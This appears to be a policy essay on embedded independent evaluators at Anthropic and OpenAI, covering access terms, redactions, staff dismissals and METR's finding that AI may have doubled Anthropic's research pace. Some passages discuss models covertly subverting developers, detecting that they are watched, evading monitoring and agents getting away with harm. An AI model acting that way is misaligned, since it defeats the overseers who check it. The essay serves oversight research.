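| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company equipment and workspace | Six people |
| Length | Ongoing, by Amodei's promise | Four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
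| Publication | METR may publish, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove information in categories fixed beforehand, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it is well funded. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

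Anthropic's new terms were a large improvement. On 1 September the company could still edit METR's summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, because METR had agreed to do the review before the new terms. The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

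Gyges had argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, however much access it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if its employees had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

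The last point is correct. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks but, unlike a bank, Anthropic can dismiss its evaluators. The company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help fund such evaluators and secure their access and independence. The worry about friendliness is harder to settle, but in its first major report under improved terms, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a question the company had strong reason to care about.

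### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors receive "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. Their access depends on what each assessment needs. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards while models are being trained or used internally.

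METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within agreed limits, and it can sample checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did during training. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.

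Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire is at least willing to say no to OpenAI.

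Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to make these agreements, but he complains that they do not meet Altman's 12 September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI did not mention that promise. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks the omission suggests that OpenAI is retreating to this weaker commitment, and hopes he is wrong.

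He is right about the wording. An employee who notices something odd can ask a colleague or open another file, while an assessor with access to "selected" models and "relevant" data depends on OpenAI to choose well. The evaluators are supposed to find problems OpenAI does not know about, so it can't always tell in advance which data will be relevant. A first phase with narrow assignments could still lead to something broader, but OpenAI would have to say so.

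Apollo also agreed not to publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from gossip and misunderstandings, but if an employee warns Apollo about a problem, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

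### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October, about five weeks before it signed these agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reported both accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

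The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't show who is right. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share information without permission, and a company can enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Either way, the case matters for embedded assessments, because evaluators learn which records to ask for largely by talking to staff, and staff who don't know what they may say will say less. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would help both sides. GovAI's paper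 includes legal protections among the terms to settle in advance.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training runs and on the computing power used for each kind of training, forecasts of how a future model would perform, and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

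METR published two documents on 5 November. One assessed the pace of research in October. The other reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the models the company had by 15 July.

Both depend on a threshold in Anthropic's policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI caused the doubling, rather than faster growth in computing power or some other input. The threshold is an early warning that a company's next models may arrive much sooner than its safety plans assume, even if it has not yet built a model that can cause a catastrophe.

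METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In its public report, Anthropic had said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also said it seemed plausible that the company exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

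An evaluator with only the public report could not have discovered this difference. The published number was accurate, but the company had left out how close it was to the threshold and how unsure its own staff were. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) had noted, from the public version alone, that Anthropic kept its "low" rating with less conviction than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

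METR (2026) had anticipated part of the problem in May, when it reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR agreed then that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that had appeared after the report and would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

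### How strong the evidence for a doubling is

Most of the METR staff who worked on the October assessment judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

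Another difficulty is that METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. For example, if the index used to rise 15 points a year on average and now rises 30, the average rate has doubled. But if the index once rose 20 points a year for a sustained period, the factor under the policy is only 1.5. METR acknowledged that a slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 may make the later increase look larger than it is.

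METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, a figure it called subjective. On that estimate, AI would account for 12 of the 15 extra points a year in the example above, enough by itself to raise the pace to 1.8 times the old one. Whether that meets the second condition depends on how strictly one reads "plausible".

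So "plausibly crossed" seems the right strength of claim for July. Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Anthropic itself came close to this view that week, when it stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Her essay also explains why a doubling of the overall pace means a much larger change in researchers' work. Effective compute is the product of training compute and better methods, and AI speeds up only the methods. Anthropic's 2024 estimates can illustrate her argument. They put yearly growth at 4.2-fold for training compute and 8.4-fold for methods (2.8 for algorithms times 3 for post-training). To double the overall rate with compute growing as before, the growth rate of methods must rise by a factor of

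(2 × ln 35.3 − ln 4.2) / ln 8.4 ≈ 2.7.

Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In her simple model, researchers' rate of finding better methods grows with the square root of their labour if computing power stays fixed. To raise that rate 2.7 times, they would need to work about 7 (2.7²) times as fast. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the faster pace, so her final, very uncertain estimate is about 10 times.

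That is the level METR had asked about in 2025, when it forecast that OpenAI's models would not make AI researchers more than ten times as fast within six months. The forecast was about another company and its period ended in May, so Cotra's figure doesn't refute it. But METR had argued that the need to review AI-written code would limit the speed-up, and if her estimate is roughly right, that limit has weakened a great deal. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR gave the polls very little weight, which was sensible because the programmers in its own 2025 trial had believed AI tools made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

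### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

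Readers therefore don't know METR's reasons for crediting most of the recent acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. A sceptic would most want to check these two points. METR acknowledged that the redactions make readers rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the loss worse, because another reader might have interpreted the evidence differently.

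Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

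This defence is self-serving but has some merit. If the danger is that AI research speeds up beyond anyone's control, a public account of how one company sped up could make it worse. But the same argument would justify removing almost any good evidence about acceleration, and Anthropic decides how far to apply it. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full material. That would at least let Congress see the evidence without needing Anthropic's permission or having to publish it.

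Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the assessment as finding development around twice as fast as a year earlier. This summary gives METR's central estimate but omits its range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### Continuous presence, specific claims or public evidence

GovAI's paper recommends that embedded assessments run continuously. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and would have to say publicly which recommendations it planned to adopt. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, and later to a government. Where continuous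 work isn't yet feasible, the paper allows periodic visits of flexible length as a stopgap.

The case for continuous work is that companies and models change quickly. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by almost 80% between one quarterly report and the next. A team inside the company can also check whether a fix worked, which Apollo had no chance to do with Claude Opus 4. The drawbacks are the cost and the risk that evaluators who share an office with company staff for years start to think like them. The paper suggests bringing in several organisations where the work needs different expertise.

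Apollo prefers to examine training runs. An assessor would study the checkpoints, training environments, reward signals and fine-tuning data that led to a model, along with how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo wants outsiders either to do this themselves or to verify the developer's claims. At OpenAI it will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

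1. Training gave the models no incentive for it.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke it do not bring it out.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Specific claims make it harder for a developer to treat a vague report as approval, and a single counterexample can refute the third claim. But an empty incident log supports the third claim only if the fourth is true, and METR and Redwood had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring weeks before Apollo started. The list also leaves out anything OpenAI and Apollo did not think of.

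METR's own proposal starts from what the public needs to know about the risk of losing control of AI, and it covers three questions. The first is what a developer's internal incidents show about its models' alignment, and whether training may have hidden worse problems. The second is whether the AI agents inside a company could get away with serious harm. The third, which METR tried to answer at Anthropic, is how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities.

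In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to describing evaluators' work as verifying or auditing. An auditor needs a precise claim and an accepted method for checking it. In her view, companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. She therefore argues that evaluators should work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Outsiders would then not have to rely on evaluators' judgement on hard questions, though they would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying.

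She expects this to help rival companies copy each other's safety methods, which they mostly learn about from public documents. It would also let scientists with no stake in going faster join the debate. Everyone could judge the evaluators too, so a company could not easily get away with hiring a friendly one.

Apollo's four claims are a partial answer to Cotra, since they are more precise than most of what companies say. Her deeper point still holds, because nobody has shown that existing tests can establish the first claim for a model that detects it is being watched. Six weeks after she wrote, her employer, METR, published a report with most of its best evidence missing. METR had followed GovAI's advice to state which redactions mattered, but readers still could not form their own view. Cotra's standard is the right one for judging a report, but evaluators can't meet it while the developer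 decides what counts as sensitive. Developers can also publish evidence directly, as OpenAI did later in November when it released data on how well its models had predicted text over time. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign.

### Would inside access improve forecasts of uplift?

Inside access can help evaluators correct a forecast's starting point. In its 2025 forecast for OpenAI, METR guessed that the company might have had an equally capable model in internal use for 60 days. At Anthropic, METR could look up the date each model, released or not, became available to most employees. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a forecast that overlooks an internal model two months ahead will be too low by a factor of about 1.5 at every later date.

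It can also correct the estimated rate of progress. With public models alone, one could explain Anthropic's recent progress as a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old pace. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible, and Mowshowitz says that adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In the earlier example, the old pace was 15 points a year and the new one was 30. Over the next six months, a return to the old pace would add 7.5 points, while a lasting acceleration would add 15. A safety margin based on the old pace would therefore be half the size needed if the acceleration lasts.

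Some evidence suggests that insiders' information would have changed outsiders' minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both were well informed by ordinary standards. But the inside information would have corrected their view of the present, and there is less evidence about forecasts. METR received Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's performance, but nobody has yet published a comparison of any of them with the result. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, so seeing a company's plans doesn't give evaluators an agreed forecast.

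Training plans would help most in forecasting the developer's next few updates. A company that intends to multiply its spending on reinforcement learning has information that trend lines don't include. Plans would help much less in forecasting the capabilities of a stolen model, which depend on the thief's budget and on techniques the developer may never use.

Evaluators need the models as well as the records to do that. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told a conference in October that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effect of the software around it (the scaffold), and that a better scaffold could put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models in the company's own scaffolds, so its assessment could not measure an elicitation gap.

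METR's assignment at OpenAI comes closer to measuring what post-training adds. METR can sample checkpoints from throughout the largest reinforcement learning run, all of which presumably descend from one pretrained model. If it ran the same dangerous-capability tests on each checkpoint, with the same scaffold and token budget, it could plot how much post-training adds to that model as the computing power used increases. Lifland and colleagues had asked for experiments of this kind in 2024. However, METR's assignment is to look for misalignment, and none of the announced assessments includes such a curve.

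People can score these forecasts even if the reasons behind them stay secret. METR published its 20-hour ceiling in 2025 without revealing the confidential information that had made it more confident. An embedded evaluator could read the training plans and publish a dated range for how a named model will score on fixed tasks in six months, while keeping the reasons private. The developer would only have to agree beforehand not to redact the range.
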